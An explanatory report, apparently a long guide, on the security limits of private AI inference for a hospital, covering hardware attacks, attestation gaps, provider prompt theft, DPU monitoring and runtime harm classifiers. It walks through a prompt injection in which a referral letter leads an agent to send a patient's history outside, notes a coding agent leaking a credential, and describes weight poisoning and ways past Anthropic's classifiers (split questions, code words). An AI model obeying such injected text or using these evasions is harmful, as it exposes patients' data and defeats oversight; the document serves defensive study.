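Most GPUs that run large models, including the H100 and B200, use a different type of memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). GPUHammer found no bit flips on an A100 with HBM. Lin, Qu and colleagues found none on an A30, which also uses HBM, or on the L4 and L40, which are newer server GPUs with GDDR6.

Data-centre GPUs since the A100 can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, so an attacker can't easily crash other customers' work. HBM3 and GDDR7 add error correction inside the memory chips. But a triple bit flip could still pass unnoticed, and similar protection in ordinary computers' DDR5 memory has already failed against Rowhammer.

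The lack of flips is encouraging but not conclusive. Each type of memory needs its own attack pattern, and researchers have tested few models because GPU memory is soldered in place. According to Lin, Yan and colleagues, NVIDIA has said in a security notice that Rowhammer may affect Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as well as older ones.

None of these attacks was shown in GPU confidential mode, and *GPUBreach* lists its effect as unknown. A confidential virtual machine should keep the hospital's notes safe from an attacker who controls the host, because it is designed on the assumption that the host is hostile. But in confidential mode the NVIDIA driver runs inside the virtual machine. If an attacker could run a program on the hospital's GPU and repeat the last step of GPUBreach there, they would gain control of the system that holds the notes, so the hospital should not let untrusted programs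 share its GPU, even within its own virtual machine.

### What owners can repair

Vendors can fix many firmware and software flaws with an update. For example, AMD processors did not properly check microcode signatures, so a host administrator could load malicious microcode. AMD released new microcode, along with new SEV firmware for some platforms, and a guest can confirm the fix in its attestation report. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* describes another flaw, announced in October 2025, that let an administrator alter the table that records who owns each memory page while SEV-SNP was starting. The flaw affected three generations of EPYC processors, and AMD issued firmware updates for it.

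| Remedy | Failure | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Microcode signature flaw | New microcode and, on some platforms, new SEV firmware |
| Update | Page-owner table writable at start-up | New firmware |
| Update | GPUBreach's route from GPU to host | A driver that checks data from the GPU, as the researchers propose |
| Configuration | Timing leak between GPUs | Customers on separate memory controllers |
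| Configuration | Leaks between GPU partitions | One customer per GPU |
| Configuration | GDDRHammer and GeForge | ECC and the IOMMU turned on |
| New silicon | Milan root seed | Fuses that software cannot rewrite |
| New silicon | Counters shared between GPU partitions | Separate counters for each partition |
| New silicon | Rowhammer itself | Memory that tracks accesses to each row, or stronger error correction |

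Stepping and cache attacks do not belong to a single group. Careful programming reduces what they reveal, and newer AMD processors hide some of the signals, but the host still schedules the guest and shares hardware with it.

The hospital can check some of these remedies better than others. A firmware update changes the version number in the attestation report, so the hospital can require the updated version. The report does not show which other customers use the same memory controller, so the hospital needs either a promise from the cloud company or a server to itself. On Milan, even the version number is unreliable, because anyone with the chip's root seed can sign a report for any version. AMD can still fix other flaws in Milan, but the hospital cannot reliably confirm that a particular server has the fix.

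## Data loss when the enclave itself is intact

Hardware without these flaws would still run whatever program the developer loaded. Neither isolation nor a signed report can establish premise 4 of the hospital's argument, that this program does not leak or misuse the notes.

### Code that keeps or exposes the notes

Suppose the developer's serving program logs every prompt so that engineers can investigate errors, and sends the log to ordinary cloud storage. The hospital's check of the signed report still succeeds because the logging code is part of the published program. Anyone with access to the storage can read the notes, even though nobody has breached the protected memory.

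Thieves look for stored prompts. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* describes how an AI coding agent pushed a credential belonging to Together AI, a model-hosting company, to a public repository. An outsider used it to download samples of prompts from June and July 2026, then tested the secrets in them. A TEE around the model would not protect samples that had already left it.

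The hospital needs someone to read the source code for instructions like this one. It also needs limits on what can leave the TEE, such as Meta's filter on log messages, in case that person misses something.

Code can also expose notes by accident. In November 2026 an attacker broke into NEAR AI, the private inference provider whose software had been under review by volunteers. The attacker got in through SGLang, the program that served NEAR AI's models. SGLang's function for updating a model's weights can run the data it receives as code, so an administrator should protect it with a password. Miller found that NEAR AI's configuration never set one. A second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let the attacker's request through from outside.

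According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have observed requests on one server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The company does not say that the attacker did so. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system outside the TEE. NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced its credentials.

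The TEE could not stop this attacker from accessing the requests, because the malicious code was running inside it. A new attestation report would presumably still have matched the reference value. Ordinary software security protects against such attacks, including putting passwords on control functions, installing updates promptly and having as few functions as possible.

### Poisoned weights, loaded correctly

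An attacker can also hide unwanted behaviour in the model. *When AI Models Become the Supply Chain Attack* (Mehta, 2026) lists poisoning among the threats that undermine trusted AI from the inside. Suppose someone tampers with the developer's training data so that the model leaves allergies out of a summary whenever the note contains a certain phrase. The developer doesn't notice, hashes the finished weights and publishes the hash.

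If the hospital's server measures the weights, the report will show the file the developer approved. This check would catch a file swapped after approval, but the weights were poisoned before the developer computed the hash. Reading the file wouldn't reveal the poisoning either, because it contains billions of numbers and no instruction about allergies.

The hospital therefore depends on tests of the model and on records of where its training data came from. Tests can easily miss a hidden trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, so a million test notes, each containing a different sequence, would cover one in a million of them. The hospital can reduce the harm by having a second program compare each summary with the allergy list in the original record.

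### Copying a model through its answers

The developer can also lose out. A rival company could open an account, send 100,000 invented patient notes, save the summaries and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The rival would not get the original weights, but it may get a model that does this one job almost as well.

The attestation report is again accurate, but this time the attacker is the customer who checks it. The TEE delivers the answers to this rival because, as a customer, the rival is entitled to them.

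Stealing the weights themselves is a different attack. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that serving software stores weights in long, predictable stretches of GPU memory, so someone who captures the raw bytes can reconstruct the model. Their system shuffles the layout to make such captures useless. Like a TEE, it hinders someone who taps the machine, but neither changes the answers a paying customer receives.

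The usual defences are identity checks and limits on use. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, the rival would need 100 days, or ten days with ten accounts. Private inference makes this abuse harder to detect because the developer can't read the prompts to tell invented notes from real ones. If the service also hides who sends each request, as Meta's and Apple's do, the developer has to apply the limit when it issues the anonymous tokens.

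### A letter that gives orders

Prompt injection does more damage when the model can act. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a database search or e-mail. Suppose the hospital's agent can search patient records and send messages:

1. A referral letter contains a hidden instruction to send the patient's full history to an outside address "for a second opinion".
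2. The agent reads the letter in order to summarise it, and the model treats the instruction as part of its task.
3. The agent retrieves the history with the search tool.
4. It sends the history with the message tool.

The agent has permission to use both tools. The report would correctly show a genuine chip, the approved program and the approved weights.

Forough and colleagues explain that ordinary cloud software follows instructions that a programmer has fixed and kept separate from the data it handles, whereas an agent decides what to do partly from the text it reads. Anyone who can supply text can therefore influence the agent's decisions. Their example is EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious e-mail could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

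A rule in the measured code can block the last step. The message tool could accept only addresses already in the patient's record, or require a nurse's approval for new ones. This works even if nothing detects that the letter is an attack. It would not stop the agent from sending the wrong patient's history to an approved address. To prevent that, the hospital would also need to check the message's content.

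A sandbox is another useful control, which protects the rest of the machine from a program by restricting what the program can reach. Forough and colleagues cite tests in which more than 75% of malicious commands succeeded against agents that ran without a sandbox. An agent that handles patient records needs both a sandbox and a TEE, which protects the agent from the rest of the machine.

### What lies outside an agent's attested boundary

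Even an agent that obeys its instructions has to send data to other systems. Forough and colleagues sketch an agent whose model, working memory, credentials and tool rules all sit in one TEE. The systems it works with are outside or only partly covered:

| Part | Where it runs | What the agent's report shows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Model, working memory, credentials, tool rules | The agent's TEE | Which code and settings the machine loaded |
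| Long-term memory, such as a searchable store of past notes | Often a separate database | Nothing |
| Tools, such as e-mail or a booking system | Other companies' servers | Nothing |
| Other agents | Their own TEEs, or ordinary servers | Nothing; each needs its own report |

This division has practical reasons. A booking system has to read the patient's name to make an appointment, and the company that runs it may not use TEEs. Long-term memory has to survive a TEE restart. The agent can encrypt a file before storing it, but a database that searches notes by meaning has to work with their content, so its operator can read the notes unless the database runs in its own TEE.

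Using several agents together creates a further problem. If the hospital's agent passes a note to a billing agent, which passes it to a coding agent, the hospital's software has checked only the first agent. It must rely on each agent to verify the next and to reject old attestation reports. Forough and colleagues list this chain of attestations as an open problem and find no established framework that covers an agent from end to end. Much of the evidence they survey comes from TEEs that answer single requests, and only part of it applies to agents.

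Data can also leak between the agent and its model. Many customers use a router, a service that forwards requests to whichever company runs the chosen model. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that one request may pass through several routers, each able to read the prompt, the access keys and the commands for tools. A compromised router can also change those commands. In one experiment, poorly secured relays on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses carried about 2 billion tokens of other people's traffic. This traffic included 99 leaked credentials and 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which was working autonomously in 401 of them.

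A TEE protects against routers only if the customer's software encrypts the request for the TEE before the first router receives it.

### Two million prompts with fake secrets

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) tested what happens to prompts after customers send them. Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Between July and November 2026, the researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake access keys for Amazon's cloud, known as canary tokens. The keys led to an empty account. Because each token appeared in only one prompt, any use of it showed which prompt someone had read.

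The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been taking data from three providers, none of which knew until the researchers told them. In the largest breach, the attacker stole every test request sent during a few short periods in late October. The stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic where it first arrived. In some cases, the attacker tried the stolen keys within hours.

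The researchers also found leaks that required no break-in. Some sellers on a marketplace where the cheapest seller handles a request turned on logging and collected what customers sent. One of them took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It did so for about two-thirds of the requests whose settings prohibited data collection or storage.

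Automated security scanning may explain some of the visits to links. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a news summary, reports that the Chinese AI company MiniMax found its security monitoring had been saving links from requests and automatically opening some of them. MiniMax turned the system off for the affected routes and deleted the links. It found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it examined. But scanning does not explain every case. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on the Chinese workplace app Feishu, and people opened it from six devices within two minutes.

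The method gives a minimum count because it misses any thief who reads a prompt but ignores the bait. It also cannot show how many real customers lost data, although Dragos considers it almost certain that the thieves copied real requests along with the planted ones.

OpenRouter, one of the largest routers, responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It said it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew the label "Zero Data Retention", which promises that a provider does not store prompts, from 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models), some as a precaution. OpenRouter said the tests had revealed no breach of its own systems, and that it would adopt the canary method for regular checks.

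### The removal of a provider that sold only TEE-based inference

OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller, relying on a post on X, says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala sells only inference in TEEs. Besides the post, two facts support Phala's inclusion. OpenRouter links to an incident report by Phala, and its traffic to Phala, previously 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, stopped after 11 November.

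The evidence suggests that the failure was in how Phala used the TEE, not in the TEE's isolation. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a "developer bypass mode" and that the attacker also had to break into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller's source for the dashboard's role is Phala's own incident report, and Phala has an interest in defending its technology. Another developer had previously reported that Phala's live traffic was passing through software left in such a bypass mode, which makes the explanation more believable.

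Whether attestation could have warned the hospital depends on what the bypass changed. If it altered the measured code or settings, the report would not have matched the reference value, and software that checked it would have refused to connect. If the bypass was in a program that handled the notes before they reached the TEE, the report could still have matched. A hospital that sent its notes through a router without encrypting them for the TEE would have been unprotected in either case.

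One of the three removals involved a TEE-based provider, a high share given Miller's estimate that such providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. Three cases are far too few to show that TEE-based providers are less safe than others, but they do show that a provider can advertise TEEs and still process requests without the protection.

### Auditing from saved reports

Miller proposes that outsiders audit private inference services using evidence that stays available. The provider publishes its source code, and public logs keep the attestation reports and the history of code changes. If the hospital learns in June that something went wrong on 20 March, an auditor can retrieve the report from that day, match the hash it contains to a version of the source code, and read the program that was handling the notes.

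The auditor then looks for places where the host could change what runs, or what the program can reach, without changing the attestation report. teemoon's reviewers spotted the missing password at NEAR AI this way. In September they also noted that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching the control functions, but they missed the bug in the proxy.

Other reviewers have missed simpler problems. Venice, a company that resells private inference, encrypts requests and answers, but the key for encrypting the answer is sent in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites every time. Anyone who controlled the server could therefore substitute their own key and read the answers. A researcher known as KTibow reported this in November, after it had gone unnoticed in four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's.

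Some limits of this approach would remain even with better reviewers. An auditor who compared NEAR AI's reports from before and during the attack would probably see the same approved software in both. The reports do not cover a dashboard or database outside the TEE, and an auditor cannot detect hidden behaviour by inspecting a model's weights. If an attacker has stolen a chip's signing key, the saved reports may be forgeries.

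Canary tokens can reveal some of these thefts because they trigger when someone uses the stolen data, whatever code was running. Dragos recommends that developers plant them in their own material. The hospital could add a few invented patients to its notes, each with a unique link, and treat any visit to one of those links as a breach.

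## Watching workloads from a separate chip

The intruder at NEAR AI ran code on a server that had started with approved software. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so detecting such an intruder requires evidence of what the machine is doing now. NVIDIA's DOCA Argus gathers this evidence from the DPU, the server's programmable network card.

### How Argus finds an intruder

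Argus uses direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read the server's memory without going through the main processor. It then has to turn the raw bytes into a list of processes, or running programs. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* and a more recent post by NVIDIA describe the main steps:

1. Argus identifies the server's version of Linux and loads a map of where that version keeps its internal records.
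2. It reads the records of running processes. Linux links these records together, so a monitor can follow the links from one process to the next.
3. It extracts details such as each program's name, location, start-up arguments, open files, network connections and hash.
4. A policy engine compares the details with what the operator expects and filters out irrelevant activity.
5. Argus reports the rest as events, which describe the state of the system, or as alerts, which call for investigation.

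The expected profile comes from how operators package AI software, usually in containers, which bundle a program with the files it needs. Containers started from the same image should behave alike, so a program that was not in the image is suspicious. Operators can also supply a list of approved hashes.

| What happens on the server | Argus's report | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A process starts | Event | Info |
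| A network connection carries more data than the operator's limit | Alert | Low |
| A process makes an area of its memory executable | Alert | Medium |
| A program runs that was not in the container image | Alert | High |
| An approved program runs with unexpected arguments | Alert | High |
| A process takes its commands from a remote computer | Alert | High |

Argus pauses between scans for a time set by the operator, so it can miss brief activity. If scans were instantaneous and one second apart, a program that ran for a fifth of a second would have a one-in-five chance of appearing in a scan.

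It can also miss an attacker who takes over an approved program without starting a new one. In NEAR AI's case, the attacker's code arrived through a function of the serving program itself, so the program's hash would have stayed the same. Argus might have raised an alert if that code had then opened a command shell or loaded a foreign library.

### Using the findings to control files

DOCA Vault uses information from Argus to decide which processes may use which files. The DPU presents network storage to the server as if it were a local drive, so requests for files on that storage pass through the DPU. Vault identifies the process, the file and the requested action, then applies the operator's rules. The hospital's server might have these:

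| Process | File | Action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program | Model weights | Read | Allow |
| Serving program | Model weights | Write | Refuse |
| Command shell | Model weights | Read | Refuse |
| Unknown program | Patient notes | Open | Refuse |

NVIDIA says Vault keeps enforcing its rules even if an attacker compromises the server's operating system. The attacker could not simply switch Vault off from the server. But Vault identifies the process making a request from records in the server's memory, and the attacker could try to alter those records so that a malicious program looks like the serving program.

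Vault also cannot stop an intruder who has taken over the serving program from reading files the program is allowed to read, and it does not protect weights or notes already in memory.

### Severity labels instead of a score

Argus attaches severity labels to its reports, and Vault allows or refuses each request. Neither produces a numerical risk score. Operators can send Argus's reports to other security software and calculate a score there, but the result depends heavily on the weights they choose.

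Suppose the hospital gives 1 point for a low-severity alert, 5 for a medium one and 25 for a high one. Thirty low-severity alerts about long-lasting network connections would score 30 points, while one high-severity alert about an intruder controlling a process from outside would score 25. A busy AI service may have good reasons to keep many connections open, so the total would rate normal activity as riskier than a break-in. Reporting the most severe alert separately avoids this problem.

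A useful score would also need to show how often a given alert means a real attack. NVIDIA gives no detection or false-alarm rates for Argus in its guide or its post, and no independent test appears to have measured them. The company claims that its system detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only tools that need no program on the server. Faster scans would make brief activity harder to miss, but they would not make the rules more accurate.

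Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who investigate alerts. If a monitor made 50,000 checks a day and wrongly raised an alert in 0.1% of them, it would produce 50 false alarms a day. With one real intrusion a year, there would be 18,250 false alarms for each intrusion.

### Evidence from counters and timing

Processors have performance counters that count events such as failed cache lookups. Intel Threat Detection Technology, developed mainly for PCs, applies machine learning to such measurements to look for ransomware and hidden cryptocurrency mining. This comes closer to a numerical score than Argus's rules do, because a classifier can estimate how well a pattern matches a known kind of attack. But legitimate programs can produce similar patterns, so a backup program that encrypts many files may look like ransomware. The classifier may also miss a serving program that copies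 patient notes to a log, because its measurements may look normal.

GPUs have counters too, but Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress them. They wanted to know whether an outsider could detect undeclared AI work on a GPU without trusting its owner. Their system sends the GPU small tasks and times its responses.

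Three of the tests load the GPU's arithmetic units with hash puzzles, matrix multiplications, or calculations that must run in sequence. A language model running at the same time delays the answers, and larger models generally delay them more. The hash puzzles need many repetitions because their solving times are random, with a standard deviation about equal to the mean. Even the average of 100 puzzles would have a standard error of about 10% of the mean.

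The fourth test checks what is in the GPU's memory. The researchers placed 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 and asked, at unpredictable times, for a calculation that used it. If a large model pushes some of this data into the server's main memory, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link:

extra time ≈ data fetched ÷ speed of the link

Fetching 20 gigabytes at 50 gigabytes per second would add 0.4 seconds. In the experiment, answers took over 0.35 seconds longer when the data was in main memory than when it was on the GPU. The test also detected a 72-billion-weight model that was too large to fit on the GPU with the data.

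The memory test barely slowed the models, but it reserves 60 gigabytes of memory. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes, so this leaves room for a 14-gigabyte model but not for many larger ones. The three arithmetic tests need less memory, but they use more power and slow the model down.

Monfared and colleagues did not set formal thresholds or measure false-positive and false-negative rates. Their graphs show clear differences under the conditions they tested, so the method is promising for detecting heavy use. It is much less useful to the hospital, because an intruder's program and the hospital's own model could keep the GPU equally busy.

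An attacker may also be able to stop the measurements. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reports a flaw in DCGM Exporter, NVIDIA software that publishes GPU statistics. Hundreds of servers exposed to the internet were vulnerable. The hospital should therefore treat missing data as a warning. Argus can send a message reporting its own failure, but an attacker who controlled the DPU could presumably block it.

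### When the DPU is the way in

On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of how an attacker could change a model's answers through the hardware it runs on. Garland (2026) says in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that NVIDIA was a partner in the work.

The attack required access to a DPU or a baseboard management controller, a small computer for managing a server remotely. Kalaycı (2026) reports in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* that certain protections also had to be off. An attacker on the DPU could then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

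The researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. Another altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that such an attack could take less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

*Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's explanation that a privileged component can change a model's weights in memory after the normal checks have finished. The file that passed the checks is still intact, but the model no longer uses the weights stored in it. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) adds that a subtle change could also lead a model that writes software to choose an unsafe component.

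Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and found them credible. Eclypsium sells protection against attacks of this kind, so it has an interest in publicising them. The demonstration also does not show how easily an outsider could get control of a DPU. NVIDIA replied that strong memory-access protections block this route, which is consistent with the result because the attack worked with protections off. The risk to the hospital therefore depends largely on how its cloud company has configured the server.

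The IOMMU protects a host's memory by limiting devices' access to it. If it blocks Argus's reads, NVIDIA tells operators to put the IOMMU into "passthrough" mode, which lets the DPU address the host's memory directly. That access could also help an intruder who takes over the DPU.

The table shows which checks would probably have caught or prevented the change. The answers are based on how each check works, not on tests.

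| Check | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing the weights file at loading | Missed | The attacker changes the weights later, in memory |
| Attesting the server at start-up | Missed, if the attack came later | The report describes the software that started |
| Running Argus on the compromised DPU | Missed | It checks programs, not the values of weights, and the attacker controls its chip |
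| Attesting the DPU's firmware | Caught, if the attacker had replaced measured firmware | The hash would differ |
| Restricting the DPU with the IOMMU | Prevented, if the restriction covered the weights | The DPU could not reach them |
| Keeping the model in a confidential virtual machine and a GPU in confidential mode | Prevented | Outside devices cannot make useful changes to the protected weights |
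| Hashing the weights in memory repeatedly | Caught | The altered weights would have a different hash |
| Asking the model fixed test questions | Uncertain | The questions might not cover the altered subject |

An attacker can also change weights without controlling a DPU. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a malicious Python module that uses Rank-One Model Editing to rewrite weights in GPU memory. This technique adds a calculated pattern to a weight matrix to change the model's output about a particular subject. Argus might miss this attack too, because the program running the module is still the approved Python interpreter.

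Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a sensor that links each task on the GPU to the Python code that launched it. The company is still researching how to detect the changed weights themselves. One possible method is to hash randomly chosen blocks. If an attacker had altered 0.6% of the blocks, checking 500 at random would find at least one altered block about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

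A smaller edit would need more checks. The checking program would also need access to the weights, so in a confidential service it would have to run inside the TEE.

### What the DPU can observe when memory is sealed

A confidential virtual machine would probably have stopped Eclypsium's attack, but it would also stop Argus from inspecting the programs inside. The processor blocks devices from accessing the virtual machine's private memory, as Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* describes for GPUs, so Argus cannot read the process records stored there.

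An outside monitor can learn little from the GPU, because confidential mode also seals the GPU's memory and turns off its performance counters. Measurements detailed enough to reveal a hidden program could also reveal something about the hospital's work.

| Evidence | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Processes on the host | Readable | Readable |
| Processes and program hashes in the virtual machine | Readable | Hidden |
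| Network traffic through the DPU | Addresses, sizes and timing; also any unencrypted content | The same |
| Storage requests through the DPU | Process, file and action | The request, but not which process made it |
| Notes and weights in the virtual machine's memory | Within reach of DMA | Hidden |
| GPU performance counters | Can be on | Off |

The loss most affects Argus's main purpose, which is to detect threats in containers that run AI workloads, according to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service*. If the hospital's containers run inside a confidential virtual machine, Argus can see the host but not the containers. Vault could still apply rules to the virtual machine as a whole, but it could not reliably distinguish the serving program from an intruder's program inside it.

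The DPU remains useful for controlling the network. NVIDIA describes a library called DOCA Flow that lets operators build firewalls on the DPU and block unauthorised connections, even when the traffic is encrypted. If an intruder inside the hospital's virtual machine tried to send notes to an unknown server, the DPU could block the connection without reading the notes. It would not stop the intruder from sending the notes through a permitted address.

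Timing tests do not need to read private memory either. Monfared and colleagues suggest that their tests could fill some of the gaps in confidential mode, but they report no results for that mode. The software inside the virtual machine would have to run the tests. Engineers would also need new reference timings, because confidential mode changes how data travels between the server and the GPU.

### Monitoring from inside

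A monitor inside the confidential virtual machine can read what the DPU cannot. Intel proposes using the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the Linux kernel, to continue measuring software after start-up. IMA can hash a file before the system runs it, record the hash in a log and add it to a running total:

new total = hash of (old total + file's hash)

On Intel TDX, the virtual machine can store this total in a hardware register whose value appears in its attestation report. The hospital recalculates the total from the log and checks that it matches the report. An intruder who runs an unapproved program cannot later delete its entry without causing a mismatch. But IMA, like Meta's measurements of new packages, can miss code that an intruder injects into a running program.

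A framework from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, combines several kinds of evidence. According to the security company Invary, the framework's first layer covers the hardware platform and its second the installed software. The third is used to check whether the system is still behaving as expected, based on evidence such as the state of the kernel, active processes and network traffic. The framework sets out what developers should check but does not include detection rates.

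An intruder may be able to deceive a monitor that runs inside the system it watches. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that even tools that observe the system from within the kernel can give false results if an attacker has compromised the monitoring program. Argus avoids this weakness by running on a separate chip.

### Whether to let the DPU in

TDISP, the standard for giving GPUs direct access to private memory, could in principle give a DPU the same access, which would combine the two approaches. However, NVIDIA's Argus guide does not list confidential virtual machines among the systems Argus supports, so this may not work for the hospital today.

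Even with support, admitting the DPU would mean trusting its hardware, firmware and operating system, as well as Argus, with the hospital's notes. NVIDIA says Argus takes information only from the operating system's records, but the guide requires it to run with enough privilege to read the whole system's memory, so that limit depends on Argus's software rather than the hardware. The records can also be sensitive, since file names and start-up arguments might contain a patient's name.

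On a rented server, the cloud company would usually manage the DPU, so letting the DPU into the protected area could give the company's administrators a way to reach the data the TEE was meant to hide from them. Attestation could show which software the DPU had started with, but the hospital would again need evidence that nobody had taken over the DPU since.

The virtual machine could instead copy its list of processes to memory that the DPU can read. This would keep the notes private, but the DPU would no longer have independent evidence of what was running. An intruder who controlled the guest's operating system could leave their own program off the list.

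A hospital renting a server is safer keeping the DPU outside the trusted boundary. The DPU can restrict network connections and watch the host, while software inside the virtual machine measures new programs and checks the weights. A hospital that owns the server and manages the DPU has less reason to exclude it, but if the DPU is included, the developer would have to trust the hospital not to use it to copy the weights.

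## Scoring requests and answers for risk while the model runs

A monitor on the DPU can report that an unapproved program has started, but it does not check what users ask the model to do. To catch a request designed to make the hospital's model reveal another patient's history, software has to examine the text, or data computed from it, and estimate how likely the request is to be harmful.

### Ratings of whole models

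Many products sold as AI risk scores rate a model before anyone deploys it. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes one that grades more than 40 models from A to F. It tests each model with over 1,000 prompts to check whether its answers are consistent and over 200 that try to make it misbehave. It also grades each model separately on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation.

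Snyk's *AI Model Risk Intelligence* (2026) describes a score from 0 to 1,000, where lower is better:

risk = attack success rate × impact

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that work against the model with a standard protective prompt in place. Suppose impact also runs from 0 to 1,000. An attack that extracts personal data 40% of the time, with an impact of 500, scores 200. An attack that makes an agent delete files 2% of the time, with an impact of 1,000, scores 20.

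Snyk, a software security company, intends attacks that rarely succeed to count for less, but attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of deleting the files, 100 attempts give about an 87% chance of deleting them at least once. The score of 20 would mislead a hospital whose agent accepts unlimited requests.

These ratings help the hospital choose a model, but not decide whether to answer a particular request, because a model's rating is the same whoever is asking. A runtime score varies with the request, and the service can act on it before the user gets the answer.

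### Classifiers that follow the answer as it grows

The classifiers in these systems are usually language models that are smaller than the one they guard and trained to estimate whether a text is harmful. Anthropic's early version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000.

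Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around it. A user could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and ask the model to reassemble them, so the prompt classifier received only harmless fragments. The user could also ask the model to use code words, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The answer classifier did not receive the prompt, so it could not identify what the code words stood for.

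Such disguises also make the model less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between those two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

Anthropic's remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt:

1. It scores the prompt before the model starts to answer.
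2. As the model writes, the classifier rereads the exchange with each new batch of tokens.
3. If the score passes a threshold, the service stops the answer.

The user keeps anything received before step 3. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, because a larger model had to read every answer. The researchers therefore put a cheaper classifier in front of it and sent only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

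### Probes inside the model

A separate classifier has to process the text from the beginning, although the main model has already done so. For every token, the main model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, that represent what it has worked out so far. A probe is a small function that uses these numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W · ψ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

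Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is a list of weights that the developer learns from labelled examples, and b is a constant. The dot means the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82. A real probe works the same way with many more activations and weights.

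A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless text. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the totals over 16 tokens during training. For example, over four tokens, totals of −3, −3, 5 and −3 average −1, which gives a probability of 27%. The third token alone would give more than 99%. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

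Training is also difficult because the labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer before it is finished. If two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for their shared opening towards 50%. The researchers gave more weight to the tokens that the probe already scored as risky, so it could score the opening as harmless without a penalty.

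Probes need very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's final design uses a probe for every exchange and calls on a separate classifier when the probe is suspicious. It then combines their totals, before converting them to a probability:

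combined total = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined total is −0.25, a probability of about 44%. The classifier can therefore offset a false alarm from the probe, but it does not simply override the probe's score.

Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious attack is one that worked on more than five of the eight questions. Compute use is relative to the older pair of classifiers.

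| System | Computing cost | Serious attacks found | Test queries | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in computation. Anthropic first measured that the older pair added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. From that figure, the new system is roughly estimated to add less than 1%, but the estimate is uncertain because the two papers tested different versions.

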